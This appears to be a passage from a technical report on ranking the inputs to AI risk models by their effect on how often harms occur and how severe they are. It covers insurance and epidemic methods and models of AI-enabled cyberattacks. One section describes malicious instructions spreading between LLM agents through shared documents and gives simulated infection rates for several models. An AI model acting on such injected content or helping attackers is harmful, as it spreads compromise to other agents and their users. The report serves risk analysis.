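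The selection error arises only in some models. If the probability of the event is a product of separate terms, one for each independent input, the inputs remain independent among the cases where the event happens. A simple chain of attack steps has this form. The error appears when one input can substitute for another, for example when attackers can enter a network either by phishing or through a software vulnerability. It also appears when the event is any loss above a threshold, since one large input can then make up for a small one.

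Cases where the event cannot happen, as in the last row, never contribute to actual harm, so some readers may object that their severity is meaningless. An analyst could also weight each input set by F, so that futures with more events count for more. In the four-input illustration, this raises the average severity from $3.5 million to $5.8 million but leaves the severity shares unchanged. In models where inputs substitute for each other, the weighting would bring back the selection error, so the weighted result should not be the main ranking.

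The averages among events are useful for predicting the size of an event that has happened, but not the effect of a change in defence. If an attack has just succeeded against a strong defence, an insurer should expect a severity of 10, because the success is evidence that the attackers had capable AI.

### Regional sensitivity analysis

In 1980, Spear and Hornberger, who worked on environmental models, published an early method for studying whether an event happens. They called it regional sensitivity analysis, and it is also known as Monte Carlo filtering. Beck and van Straten (1983), in *Uncertainty and Forecasting of Water Quality*, describe an application to the Peel-Harvey Inlet in Australia, where nutrients were causing excessive plant growth and field data were sparse. People who model AI risk also have sparse data.

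Young explains the method in *The Validity and Credibility of Models for Badly Defined Systems*, a chapter of the same book. The analyst first defines a "behaviour", which can be any recognisable pattern in the output. His example is stagflation, when a simulated economy has high inflation, no growth and high unemployment at the same time. The analyst then runs the model many times with random inputs and sorts the runs by whether they show the behaviour. An input is important for the behaviour if its distribution clearly differs between the two groups.

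The usual measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the input's two cumulative distribution curves:

d = max over x of |F_X|behaviour(x) − F_X|no behaviour(x)|

In the four-input illustration, suppose the behaviour is an attack frequency in the top 10% of its range. In a very large sample, the distances are 0.58 for AI capability, 0.46 for attackers, 0.34 for defence and zero for exposure. The ranking for ln F has the same order. With 500 runs, of which 50 show the behaviour, chance alone produces distances of up to about 0.20, so the analyst could still identify all three inputs that matter.

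The method needs no special sampling plan, and it works for outcomes that are hard to express as a single number. But Young's criterion for importance is statistical significance, which depends on the size of the groups as well as on the effect. *QSDsan* (2022) applied the method to a wastewater treatment model and found that one input's distance of 0.113 for the legal limit on total nitrogen was not significant, while another input's smaller distance of 0.102 for a limit on a narrower group of nitrogen compounds was. An analyst should therefore rank inputs by distance and use the significance test only to screen out noise.

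In the same wastewater results, which inputs matter depends on which limit defines the outcome. One input mattered for the limit on total nitrogen but had no significant effect on the narrower limit, and a different input mattered only for the narrower limit.

Raguet and Marrel also note that the method has difficulty when the behaviour is rare, because one group then contains few runs. They add that it is poorly suited to studying interactions between inputs, like other methods that examine one input at a time.

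### Target and conditional sensitivity analysis

Raguet and Marrel proposed a more general approach. The analyst first chooses a "critical domain" of outputs, such as all losses above $1 billion. Target sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects whether the output falls in the critical domain. Conditional sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the output within that domain. Marrel and Chabridon developed both methods further in *Statistical developments for target and conditional sensitivity analysis* (2021) and applied them to a simulated severe accident in a nuclear reactor.

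One of Raguet and Marrel's tests shows how the two rankings can differ. The output is the smaller of two inputs: N, which is standard normal, and U, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A model of harm would have a similar form if damage were limited both by what attackers can do and by what they can reach. The critical domain is the top 10% of results, those above 0.62.

Over the whole range of results, N is much more important than U because it is often far below zero. N also matters more for reaching the critical domain, but by a smaller margin: it is too low in 73% of cases, while U is too low in 62%. Within the critical domain, U matters more because N is above 1 in 59% of those cases, and U alone then determines the result.

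A second test used a standard function with three inputs:

Y = sin(X₁) + 5 sin²(X₂) + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin(X₁)

X₁ was the most important input overall, followed by X₂ and X₃, which were about equally important. For whether the output reached the critical domain, meaning the top 10% of values (those above 6.31), X₃ was about as important as X₁, and X₂ mattered much less because its term can never exceed 5. Within the critical domain, X₃ dominated because it is raised to the fourth power. Both tests used artificial functions and a critical domain with a probability of 10%. Raguet and Marrel acknowledge that the methods still need testing on rarer events, which matter most for AI risk.

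For target analysis, the analyst can replace the output with 1 inside the critical domain and 0 outside it, and then use any of the usual statistics. When the domain is rare, nearly all the values are zeros. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) notes that such a hard cut-off also discards the information in near misses. A smooth weight can recover some of it. If c is the threshold and σ is the standard deviation of the output, Raguet and Marrel use:

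w(y) = exp(−max(c − y, 0) / (0.2σ))

A run that misses the threshold by 0.2σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one that misses it by σ gets less than 0.01. In their tests, this smoothing often made the results more stable. They suspect that this may be partly because it mixes the target ranking with the ordinary one. With one statistic, the two rankings became identical. An analyst should therefore compare the rankings with and without smoothing. Smoothing is unnecessary if the model calculates the probability of the event directly, as in the procedure above.

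Conditional analysis is harder because the inputs depend on each other within the critical domain. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that restricting the output also restricts the inputs. The ordinary pick-freeze estimate of a Sobol index therefore no longer works. Marrel and Chabridon found that the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of general dependence that suits small samples, performed well for both kinds of analysis. The open-source software OpenTURNS can calculate the criterion for both.

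Conditional analysis describes the cases that reach the critical domain, including the effects of selection, so even a better estimate does not turn it into a ranking for M. In the example with two levels of defence, the analysis would correctly show that defence and severity are related among events, although strengthening the defence would not make any event worse.

### Frequency and severity in insurance

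Insurers have separated occurrence from severity for decades, using claims data instead of expert estimates. Their simplest tool is a two-part or "hurdle" model. One equation gives the probability that a policyholder has any loss at all, and a second gives the size of the loss if there is one:

expected loss = P(loss > 0) × average loss, given that loss > 0

The two equations can contain different factors, or the same factor with different effects. In a frequency–severity model, the first equation models the number of claims and the second models the size of each claim. Shi and Zhao (2019) explain in *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* that the standard version assumes the number of claims and their sizes are independent after accounting for the factors in the equations.

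Shi and Zhao tested whether the number of claims is independent of their size, using data from a fund that insures the buildings of local governments in Wisconsin. The data for 2009 and 2010 covered 2,080 policy-years, 68% of them without a claim. Policyholders with more claims tended to have smaller ones. In a simple model, the correlation parameter between number and size was −0.28, with a standard error of 0.02. The relationship remained negative after they controlled for factors such as the type of local government and the cause of the damage. Property insurance claims are poor evidence about AI, but they show that analysts should not assume that frequency and severity are independent, or that they always rise together.

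Shi and Zhao also simulated data to test the effect of ignoring the dependence. The standard model overestimated the effect of one factor on severity by 9% when the correlation was 0.5 and by 15% when it was 0.9. Its estimates for frequency stayed within about 1% of the correct values. The severity estimates are less accurate because they use only policyholders who had claims, and those policyholders are not typical if frequency and severity are related. This is similar to the selection error, so an analysis can be right about occurrence and still be wrong about severity.

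*On Copula-based Collective Risk Models* (Oh, Ahn and Lee, 2019) describes three ways to model the dependence between the number of claims and their size. The first is a hidden factor that affects both, which plays the same role as a shared input such as AI capability. The second is a copula, and the third is to use the number of claims to predict their size. For an AI risk model, the first is usually best, because an analyst can rank a named input.

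Oh and colleagues also warn against comparing the number of claims with their average size. Even if the size of each loss does not depend on the number of losses, the average of many losses varies less than the average of a few. The average loss from 16 attacks has a quarter of the standard deviation of the loss from a single attack. Years with few attacks will therefore include most of the unusually high and unusually low averages, which could be mistaken for a relationship between frequency and severity. Analysts who collect data on AI incidents should record each loss separately where possible.

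These methods answer related but different questions:

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ranking for F | Which inputs affect how often the event happens? |
| Ranking for M, using every input set | Which inputs would affect the size of the event if it happened? |
| Ranking for F × M | Which inputs affect the average loss per year? |
| Regional sensitivity analysis | Which inputs have different values in runs with and without the outcome? |
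| Target sensitivity analysis | Which inputs affect whether the output reaches the critical domain? |
| Conditional sensitivity analysis | Which inputs go with larger or smaller outputs within the critical domain? |
| Hurdle model | In past data, which factors go with having any loss, and which with its size? |
| Dependent frequency–severity model | Do cases with more events also have larger or smaller ones? |

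### Moving the threshold

All of these methods depend on what counts as an event. Insurers meet this problem with deductibles, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. If policyholders do not report losses below the deductible, raising it reduces the number of claims the insurer sees and changes their sizes. Shi and Zhao report that when small losses are missing in this way, ignoring the dependence between frequency and severity biases the estimates of both.

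The definition of an event can move an input from one ranking to the other. In the four-input illustration, every attack counted as an event, whatever its size. We can now give each attack a minimum loss, m, and a chance of (m/h)² that its loss exceeds any higher amount h. This is a Pareto distribution, a common choice for heavy-tailed losses, and the average loss is 2m. If ln m = 0.5C + 1.5S plus a constant, the original equation for M still holds and the rankings don't change.

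Now let only attacks with a loss above h count as events, where h is 200 times the central value of m. This is higher than m in more than 99.9% of input sets. The frequency of events becomes F × (m/h)², so its logarithm is:

ln F_h = 0.8A + 2.0C − 0.6D + 3.0S + constant

The average loss in an attack that exceeds the threshold is 2h, whatever the values of the inputs. The rankings change completely:

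| Input | Occurrence, all attacks | Severity, all attacks | Occurrence, only losses above h | Severity, only losses above h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers (A) | 32% | 0% | 5% | No effect |
| AI capability (C) | 50% | 10% | 29% | No effect |
| Defence (D) | 18% | 0% | 3% | No effect |
| Exposure (S) | 0% | 90% | 64% | No effect |

Exposure goes from having no effect on occurrence to being its most important input, although the attacks have not changed. It used to determine how large an event was, and now it mainly determines whether an attack is large enough to count as an event. The change is unusually complete because losses follow a Pareto distribution. If very large losses were rarer, exposure would probably still have some effect on severity above the threshold.

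Laws and company policies on AI risk often define catastrophes by their size. Under the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, for example, inputs that determine the damage per attack also affect the probability of a catastrophe. An analyst who wants to keep the probability and severity rankings separate should define the event by what happens, such as attackers taking over the control system of an electricity grid, and count the harm only in the severity calculation. If the decision depends on a legal threshold, the analyst should use that threshold and repeat the ranking with a lower and a higher one. Gradual loss of control needs the same check because it has no obvious threshold. Rankings from two studies are comparable only if both define the event the same way.

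## What changes when harm spreads from one system to the next?

In the models so far, an event happens and then does its damage, but some harms grow by spreading from one system to the next. For example, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks) might read a malicious instruction in a shared document and copy it into documents that other agents read. Many such chains stop after one or two agents, while a few could reach thousands. The event to model is then a large outbreak. Epidemiologists have equations for the chance that a chain grows into one, which is the occurrence part of the model, and for the share of the population it reaches, which severity depends on.

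### Average spread and uneven spread

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes while nearly all others are unaffected. Every chain of cases eventually dies out if R is below 1, but a chain can keep growing if R is above 1, though it may still die out early by chance.

The dispersion, k, describes how unevenly cases spread. Epidemiologists usually assume that the number of new cases each case causes follows a negative binomial distribution with mean R and variance R + R²/k. A small k means that a few cases cause most of the others. If R is 2, the share of cases that infect nobody is 14% when k is very large (even spread), 33% when k is 1 and 74% when k is 0.1.

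### The chance of an outbreak and its final size

Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one case dies out. If the first case causes no new cases, the chain ends. If it causes one, that case's chain must also die out, which has probability q. If it causes two, both chains must die out, which has probability q². With pₙ as the probability of causing n new cases:

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

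For the negative binomial distribution, this simplifies to:

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The equation always has the solution q = 1, but when R is above 1 it also has a smaller solution, which is the correct one. If R is 2 and k is 1, the equation becomes q = 1/(3 − 2q), and the smaller solution is 0.5. The chance of a large outbreak, 1 − q, is therefore 50%. For the same R, the chance is 80% with even spread and about 11% when k is 0.1.

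The final affected share of the population, z, in a large outbreak is the positive solution of:

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Over the whole outbreak, cases transmit the harm an average of Rz times per member of the population. If these transmissions reach members at random, each member escapes all of them with probability exp(−Rz). Dispersion does not affect this probability because differences between individual cases average out in a large outbreak.

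| R | Chance of outbreak, even spread | Chance, k = 1 | Chance, k = 0.1 | Final affected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 7% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 11% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 16% | 94% |

R affects both the chance of an event and its size, while k affects only the chance. Changes in R affect size most when R is near 1. Raising R from 1.1 to 1.5 adds 40 percentage points to the share of systems affected, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 14.

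### Ranking R and k

Suppose an analyst considers the 12 combinations of R and k in the table equally likely. Their shares of the variance are:

| Source of variance | Chance of outbreak (occurrence) | Final share (severity) | Chance × final share (expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 37% | 100% | 51% |
| k | 52% | 0% | 34% |
| Interaction | 11% | 0% | 15% |

The dispersion ranks first for occurrence and has no effect on severity, while R, a shared input, ranks first for expected loss.

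A full model also needs the number of first cases, or seeds. The frequency of large outbreaks is the number of seeds per year multiplied by 1 − q. Severity is z multiplied by population size and the harm per affected member. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also separates the chance of a seed from its spread. If an agent spontaneously starts behaving unsafely in one decision out of a million, a system that makes a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of producing at least one seed. With many seeds, even very uneven spread offers little protection. If R is 2 and k is 0.1, ten independent seeds have a 69% chance of starting at least one large outbreak.

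Simulations of spread are prone to the selection error described in the previous section because modellers often calculate the final size only from runs that take off. *A Machine Learning Framework for Constructing Heterogeneous Contact Networks* (2026), for instance, excludes simulations that die out early. This is correct for one fixed set of inputs, but pooling runs with different inputs can make the dispersion k appear to affect size. In the example, the average size among large outbreaks is then 79% when k is 0.1 and 76% when spread is even. This difference arises only because chains with a small k rarely take off unless R is high. The analyst can avoid the error by calculating z separately for each set of inputs.

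### Unequal infectiousness and unequal susceptibility

The equations assume a large population whose members are all equally susceptible and equally likely to meet one another (random mixing). They also assume that nobody reacts to the outbreak and that each member can be affected only once. An AI agent may be affected again after an operator resets it, so z may not describe a long outbreak among agents well.

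k is absent from the severity ranking because all systems are equally susceptible. Miller (2007), in *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population*, proved that, for a fixed average chance of transmission in a large random network, differences in infectiousness reduce only the chance of an outbreak, and differences in susceptibility reduce only its size. Simulations on a network of 100,000 members agreed well with the theory.

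The following invented example shows the practical difference. A harm has an R of 3 and would otherwise spread evenly. Three safeguards each reduce R to 1.5:

| Safeguard | Chance of outbreak from one case | Final affected share |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every agent's chance of passing on the harm | 58% | 58% |
| Stop half of the agents from passing it on at all | 29% | 58% |
| Make half of the agents immune | 58% | 29% |

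An analyst who used R as the only output would rate the three safeguards as equal. *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (2008) recommends measures that affect infectiousness unevenly to prevent an epidemic, and measures that affect susceptibility unevenly to limit its size.

These comparisons depend on what the analyst holds fixed. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) confirms that, if average susceptibility is fixed, outbreaks are largest when all members of a population are equally susceptible. But if the analyst fixes the average exposure needed to infect a member, the outbreak may be much smaller in that population than in one where susceptibility varies.

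### What determines R among AI agents

Wu and colleagues break R down into inputs that an analyst could measure. If all agents are alike, R is the average number of agents that receive unsafe content from one affected agent, multiplied by the chance that a recipient acts on it and can pass it on. The number of recipients, or fan-out, depends on how often the affected agent shares its work and how long it does so before it recovers or is isolated. If an affected agent sends unsafe content to five others and each has a 30% chance of acting on it and being able to pass it on, R is 1.5. Faster isolation would reduce both the chance of an outbreak and its size.

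R also matters below the threshold of 1, where the expected number of cases in a chain, including the first, is 1/(1 − R). That is two cases when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Wu and colleagues have not measured R in a real deployment. They warn that analysts cannot determine it from a test of a single hand-off between agents, because the test does not show how many agents receive the content next.

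*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which examines financial trading systems built on language models, uses a similar calculation for spread from one compromised agent. It notes that making each transmission ten times less likely does not reduce spread if the fan-out also grows tenfold. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the fan-out is the number of agents minus one. By this calculation, once there are more than ten agents, R exceeds 1 even for the most resistant language model considered. The number of agents, which would otherwise affect only severity, then becomes a shared input.

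### Measurements from simulated workplaces

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates both R and k for language-model agents. The researchers simulated groups of 30 personal assistants whose users exchanged documents, and introduced malicious content at three points in each group. They ran three groups for each of four language models and traced which assistant had infected which.

The table applies the equations above to their estimates. Three of the 30 assistants receive the content at the start, so the predicted share z is the solution to z = 1 − 0.9 exp(−Rz), which counts those three as affected.

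| Language model | Early R | k | Predicted chance of outbreak from one case | Predicted share affected | Share reached in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | over 1,000 | 44% | 58% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 32% | 85% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 | 39% | 70% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 | 29% | 71% | 90–100% |

GPT-5.6 Luna has the lowest R but the highest predicted chance of an outbreak, because its transmissions are spread evenly across infected assistants. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest R and the largest predicted outbreak, but a lower chance of an outbreak than GPT-5.6 Luna. Across all four models, R was 1.66 and k was 0.79. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions.

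The order of the models is weak evidence, however. Each early R is based on only 19 to 30 infected assistants, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised Kimi-K2.6's figure. The researchers estimated k from all infected assistants but early R only from those infected in the first 15 time steps. They also developed the malicious content separately for each model, with very different amounts of effort.

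For two of the models, the content reached many more assistants than the equation predicts. One likely reason is that documents stay in circulation. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. The assistants also did not mix at random, since their users' work determined which assistants read which documents. Early R may also be too low, because it does not count transmissions to assistants that were already infected.

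Estimating k from outbreak sizes might require data on many outbreaks. Miller (2019), in *Distribution of outbreak sizes for SIR disease in finite populations*, derived the probability of every possible outbreak size in a small population and tried to infer the inputs from simulated outbreaks. It took many observations to distinguish between combinations of inputs with the same R. Tracing who infected whom, as in the study of assistants, gives more direct evidence about k.

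### How sensitive are outbreak forecasts?

In *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2025) studied how errors in the data affect the predicted chance of an outbreak. They considered values of R from 0.8 to 4 and of k from 0.01 to 10. For each pair, they made 1,000 sets of tiny random changes to the probabilities pₙ, solved for q again and measured the relative change in q.

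When k was above 0.3, forecasts were most sensitive near R = 1, where large outbreaks first become possible. When k was 0.3 or less, they were most sensitive at a higher R. This may be because the chance of an outbreak can change only slightly near the threshold when k is low. For example, when k is 0.1, the chance is only 2% at an R of 1.1 (see the first table in this section). Boudreau and colleagues say the exact mechanism remains an open question.

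The analysis changed the probabilities pₙ directly, so it does not rank R against k. It also measures the response to small errors, which can differ greatly from the total uncertainty. For the 2009 influenza outbreak in Italy, the sensitivity score was 0.52 to 0.54, but the estimated chance of an outbreak ranged only from 37% to 42% because the data on R and k were good. For COVID-19 in China in 2020, the score was only 0.08 to 0.28, yet the chance ranged from 6% to 21% because R and k were much less certain. The estimates for AI agents are less certain still, so an analyst should rank R and k with a global sensitivity analysis.

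### Contamination by synthetic data

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, applied global sensitivity analysis to a different kind of spread. AI models produce text that enters collections of training data, and new models trained on those collections may produce worse or less varied text. Wang treats the data collections and the AI models as two populations that contaminate each other:

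R = √( β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)) )

The subscripts D and M stand for data and models. β is the rate of contamination, γ the rate of cleaning or retraining, and μ the rate at which old data or models go out of use. With the baseline values, R is 2.62. Since R is a geometric mean over the two steps, a full cycle from data to models and back multiplies contamination by R², or about 6.9.

Wang varied all six inputs over assumed uniform ranges and calculated Sobol indices from 7,168 evaluations of R:

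| Input | Total Sobol index for R |
|---|---|
| Detection and removal of contaminated data (γ_D) | 0.324 |
| Contamination of data by models (β_D) | 0.280 |
| Retraining of models on clean data (γ_M) | 0.277 |
| Contamination of models by data (β_M) | 0.204 |
| Retirement of models (μ_M) | 0.032 |
| Obsolescence of data (μ_D) | 0.022 |

The ranking depends heavily on the assumed ranges. β_D and β_M enter the formula in the same way, so apart from sampling error, their indices differ only because Wang gave them different ranges. R was above 1 in 98.2% of the evaluations, but Wang stresses that this figure also depends on the ranges and does not measure the real world.

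These indices measure the inputs' effects on R alone, so they don't rank the inputs by their effect on occurrence or severity. Wang's equations describe average behaviour, so contamination always persists when R is above 1, and they leave out the possibility that it dies out by chance. To study occurrence, an analyst could rank the inputs by their effect on whether R exceeds 1, although R was below 1 in fewer than 2% of the evaluations. For severity, the natural output to analyse is the long-run share of contaminated data or models, which may not respond to the inputs in the same way as R.

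Wang also compared the equations with a simulation of individual models and data collections. The equations explained about 97% of the variation in the simulated results when every model had similar influence, but only 29% when a fifth of the models had ten times as much traffic as the rest. The equations have no input for uneven spread, so a sensitivity analysis of them could not detect this problem.

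## What have models of AI misuse found?

Models of AI misuse multiply the frequency of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success, so an analyst could use them to rank inputs separately for occurrence and severity. The three studies in this section analyse only the product of these factors or hold some of them fixed, and in two of them AI cannot change the harm per success. Their results still show some cases where AI affects occurrence and severity differently.

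### Nine models of cybercrime

In December 2025, researchers from SaferAI and other organisations published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which covers nine kinds of attack. These are phishing, data theft, the sale of stolen access to other criminals, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware attacks on small companies, ransomware attacks on large companies, sabotage of small electricity utilities, sabotage of large ones, and espionage. The researchers chose them by combining types of attacker, target and method, then removing combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to another or unlikely to change with AI. The attackers range from amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top cyber units of leading states.

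Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected annual loss in dollars. The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the chance of success determine whether an event happens, and the damage per successful attack determines how large it is.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities that its parts succeed. These parts come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or spreading through it. The analysts included the tactics that could make an attack fail and assumed that all of them must succeed. Despite its name, the tactic called Impact covers whether the final step of an attack works, such as encrypting the victim's files, so it affects whether the attack succeeds and not how much damage it does.

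The analysts represent each model as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The arrows run from the AI system's benchmark scores to the factors and the individual attack steps. For a fixed set of benchmark scores, each simulation run uses one randomly chosen expert's estimates.

The analysts ran the simulation for attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with a future AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 results are now out of date. The best AI solved 55% of Cybench tasks at that time, but about 93% by July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues.

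### Where AI raises the expected harm

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about the victims. Expected harm was higher still with AI that solves every benchmark task. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI. These results may understate the increase, because eight of the nine scenarios rely entirely on the simulated experts described earlier, who estimated smaller effects than the human experts did.

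Expected harm and the chance of success sometimes moved in different directions. In ransomware attacks on large companies, AI raised the chance of success, but expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools would hinder the criminals and lead to smaller ransoms. In the data theft scenario, the chance of success did not rise, but the number of attacks increased sharply and expected harm rose. Someone who looked only at expected harm would conclude that AI makes ransomware attacks on large companies less of a problem, and would miss the predicted rise in their success rate.

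The fall in expected harm may not be real, however. The analysts noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline. Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of $2 million and limits of $1 million and $50 million. The PERT formula given earlier puts the average at $9.8 million. An expert who thinks AI makes attacks worse might raise the best guess to $3 million but give limits of $2 million and $6 million. The average then drops to $3.3 million, only because the expert left out the worst cases.

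To divide the increase in expected harm among the four factors, the analysts used Shapley values, the same idea from game theory as the Shapley effects described earlier. Here the values explain a change in the average, not the variance. Because the model is a product, the calculation reduces to logarithms. If B is a factor's average without AI and U its average with AI, the factor's share is:

share_i = ln(U_i / B_i) / Σ |ln(U_j / B_j)|

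Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, the attempts per attacker by 1.1, the chance of success by 1.4 and the damage per success by 1.2. Expected harm is then about 2.8 times as high. On a log scale, attackers account for 40% of the increase, attempts for 9%, the chance of success for 33% and damage for 18%. The first three factors affect whether a harmful event happens, so occurrence accounts for 82% of the increase and severity for the remaining 18%.

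No single factor was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The most important factor in one scenario could be insignificant or negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, because the simulated experts thought further attempts would attract the police and require infrastructure the attackers lacked.

These shares do not measure how large the increase is, because their absolute values always add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of attackers and halved the damage, the shares would be +50% and −50%, even though expected harm would not change. When the factors change only slightly, a tiny change in one of them can account for most of the 100%, which may be why the shares were more extreme with the AI of October 2025 than with the more capable future AI.

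### Which attack steps does AI help most?

The analysts used the same calculation to divide the change in the chance of success among the tactics. Five had more influence than the others: Initial Access (getting into the network), Execution (running malicious code), Privilege Escalation (gaining administrator rights), Lateral Movement (spreading to other machines) and Impact. The paper's executive summary lists only Initial Access, Execution and Impact. The tactics' influence varied so much between scenarios that Initial Access was among the most important in many but had a negative share in others.

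The ranking depends partly on how the analysts built the models. In some scenarios they set the chance of success for preparatory work, such as researching the victim, to 100%. If AI improves this work, the benefit appears as a higher chance of success at a later step, so preparation can score low even when AI helps with it.

Tests on AI systems point to somewhat different steps from the experts' ranking. Anterola and colleagues cite an evaluation by Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in which AI agents were tested on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The agents had most trouble with spreading through the network and getting data out of it. The two results are compatible, since AI could help most with the steps that are already easiest for it. But an attack is limited by its hardest step, so improvement at those two steps might matter more for future models than the experts'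 ranking suggests.

### Which factor is most uncertain?

The factor that AI changes most may not be the one analysts know least about. The table continues the invented example and adds an uncertainty range for each factor. Each factor has an independent log-uniform distribution over its range.

| Factor | Effect of AI | Share of the increase in harm | Range of uncertainty | Share of the log-variance |
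|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | × 1.5 | 40% | Factor of 3 | 5% |
| Attempts per attacker | × 1.1 | 9% | Factor of 2 | 2% |
| Chance of success | × 1.4 | 33% | Factor of 3 | 5% |
| Damage per attack | × 1.2 | 18% | Factor of 100 | 88% |

AI raises the number of attackers most, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from the damage.

The cyber analysts varied all four factors together and used Borgonovo's delta to measure how much each contributed to the uncertainty in total harm. They concluded that the factors contribute about equally. The two rankings therefore differ most clearly on the number of attempts per attacker, which was never the main reason AI raised expected harm but contributed about as much uncertainty as the other factors.

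The evidence that the factors contribute equally is weak. The analysts infer this because no single factor explains the distribution of total harm, but that would also be true if the contributions were very unequal. In the earlier ransomware example, cost accounts for 73% of the log-variance and the number of groups for only 9%, yet no input explains the expected loss by itself.

The sampling method could also make the factors look more equal than they are, because each run uses a single expert's estimates. Suppose one expert is certain that there are 10 criminal groups and that an attack costs $1 million, while another is certain that there are 11 groups and that an attack costs $100 million. Anyone who knows the number of groups in a run can then tell whose estimates are in it, and therefore the cost of an attack. Both inputs get the same delta, even though the experts differ by 10% on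 one and by a factor of 100 on the other. Sampling one expert at a time is a good way to estimate total uncertainty, but it makes it hard to tell which input is responsible.

The human experts' answers suggest that the contributions are unequal. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. As the AI became more capable, their disagreement grew for quantities but not for probabilities. Some of this difference is unavoidable because a probability cannot exceed 1.

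The ranking omits AI capability because the analysts fixed it at one of three levels in each analysis. Capability is a shared input in these models, since the benchmark scores can influence all four factors. The analysts could use the same network to give the scores a distribution instead of a fixed level, and then rank capability alongside the other inputs.

They did not rank the inputs separately for occurrence and severity either, although their simulation runs contain the necessary data. For occurrence, an analyst could rank the number of attackers, the attempts and the individual attack steps by their effect on the number of successful attacks. A severity ranking would need a more detailed model, because damage per attack is the only severity factor in this one. The analyst would have to split it into parts such as the ransom, the cost of recovery and the business lost during the disruption.

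### Larger victims and missing disasters

AI could also make the average attack more severe by letting criminals attack larger victims. Four of the nine models form two pairs that compare small and large victims. In the ransomware pair, gangs seek about $100,000 from a small company or about $1 million from a large one. AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but had little effect on the number attacking large ones. If this pair were combined into one model, AI would make the average ransomware attack less severe even if the damage to each company stayed the same. In the other pair, the number of attackers targeting large utilities rose relative to the number targeting small ones, but the number of successful attacks on large utilities rose less.

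The models treat each step as a complete success or failure. A real attacker might encrypt only half of a network or leave traces that make recovery more expensive. The analysts acknowledge that such partial results could change the damage or the chance of success at later steps. Leaving them out removes a plausible link between whether an event happens and how large it is.

Rare disasters are a larger gap in the models. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, but a few extreme attacks may account for much of that average, and people find such attacks hard to judge intuitively. The analysts recommend modelling these attacks separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which the models were not designed to estimate.

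Two other objections concern assumptions that raise the estimates. First, the risk models leave out new defences, including those that use AI. The analysts reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that later versions could include defence. Second, the analysts assume that criminals have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. They reply that people can still get around the safeguards of even the most advanced AI systems. If safeguards improve, an analyst could add an input for the probability that an attacker gets access and multiply the uplift by it.

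*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, but suggests that comparing them may still help to set priorities. Such comparisons are reasonable if the errors are similar on both sides. Comparing occurrence with severity is less safe, because the simulated experts matched the human experts well on probabilities but poorly on quantities such as damage.

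### A score with a fixed harm

For biological misuse, there are far fewer past events to learn from. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, propose a score for the instructions that a language model gives to someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the instructions into steps.
2. Estimate each step's chance of success from its similarity to past examples whose results are known, such as answers to benchmark questions.
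3. Multiply the chances to get the probability that the whole attempt succeeds.
4. Multiply this by the average number of casualties in past attacks of the same type.

For example, a 1% chance of success and an average of 100 casualties give a score of one casualty per attempt. To get a yearly figure, Kim and Potluri multiply the score by 30, the number of mass murders they count in the United States in 2017. This assumes that each of these killers would attempt a biological or chemical attack with the help of AI.

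In Kim and Potluri's risk model, only the chances of success change with the AI model. The yearly rate and the harm for each type of weapon are fixed. In both cases where they give all the figures, the risk score equals the estimated chance of success multiplied by the historical average, apart from rounding. A sensitivity analysis for severity would therefore give a result of zero for every input that depends on AI, but only because the risk model cannot represent an effect of AI on severity.

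The historical averages are also uncertain. One comes from only five major events, so a single unusual attack could change it greatly. Varying the harm over a plausible range would show how much of the uncertainty comes from this input.
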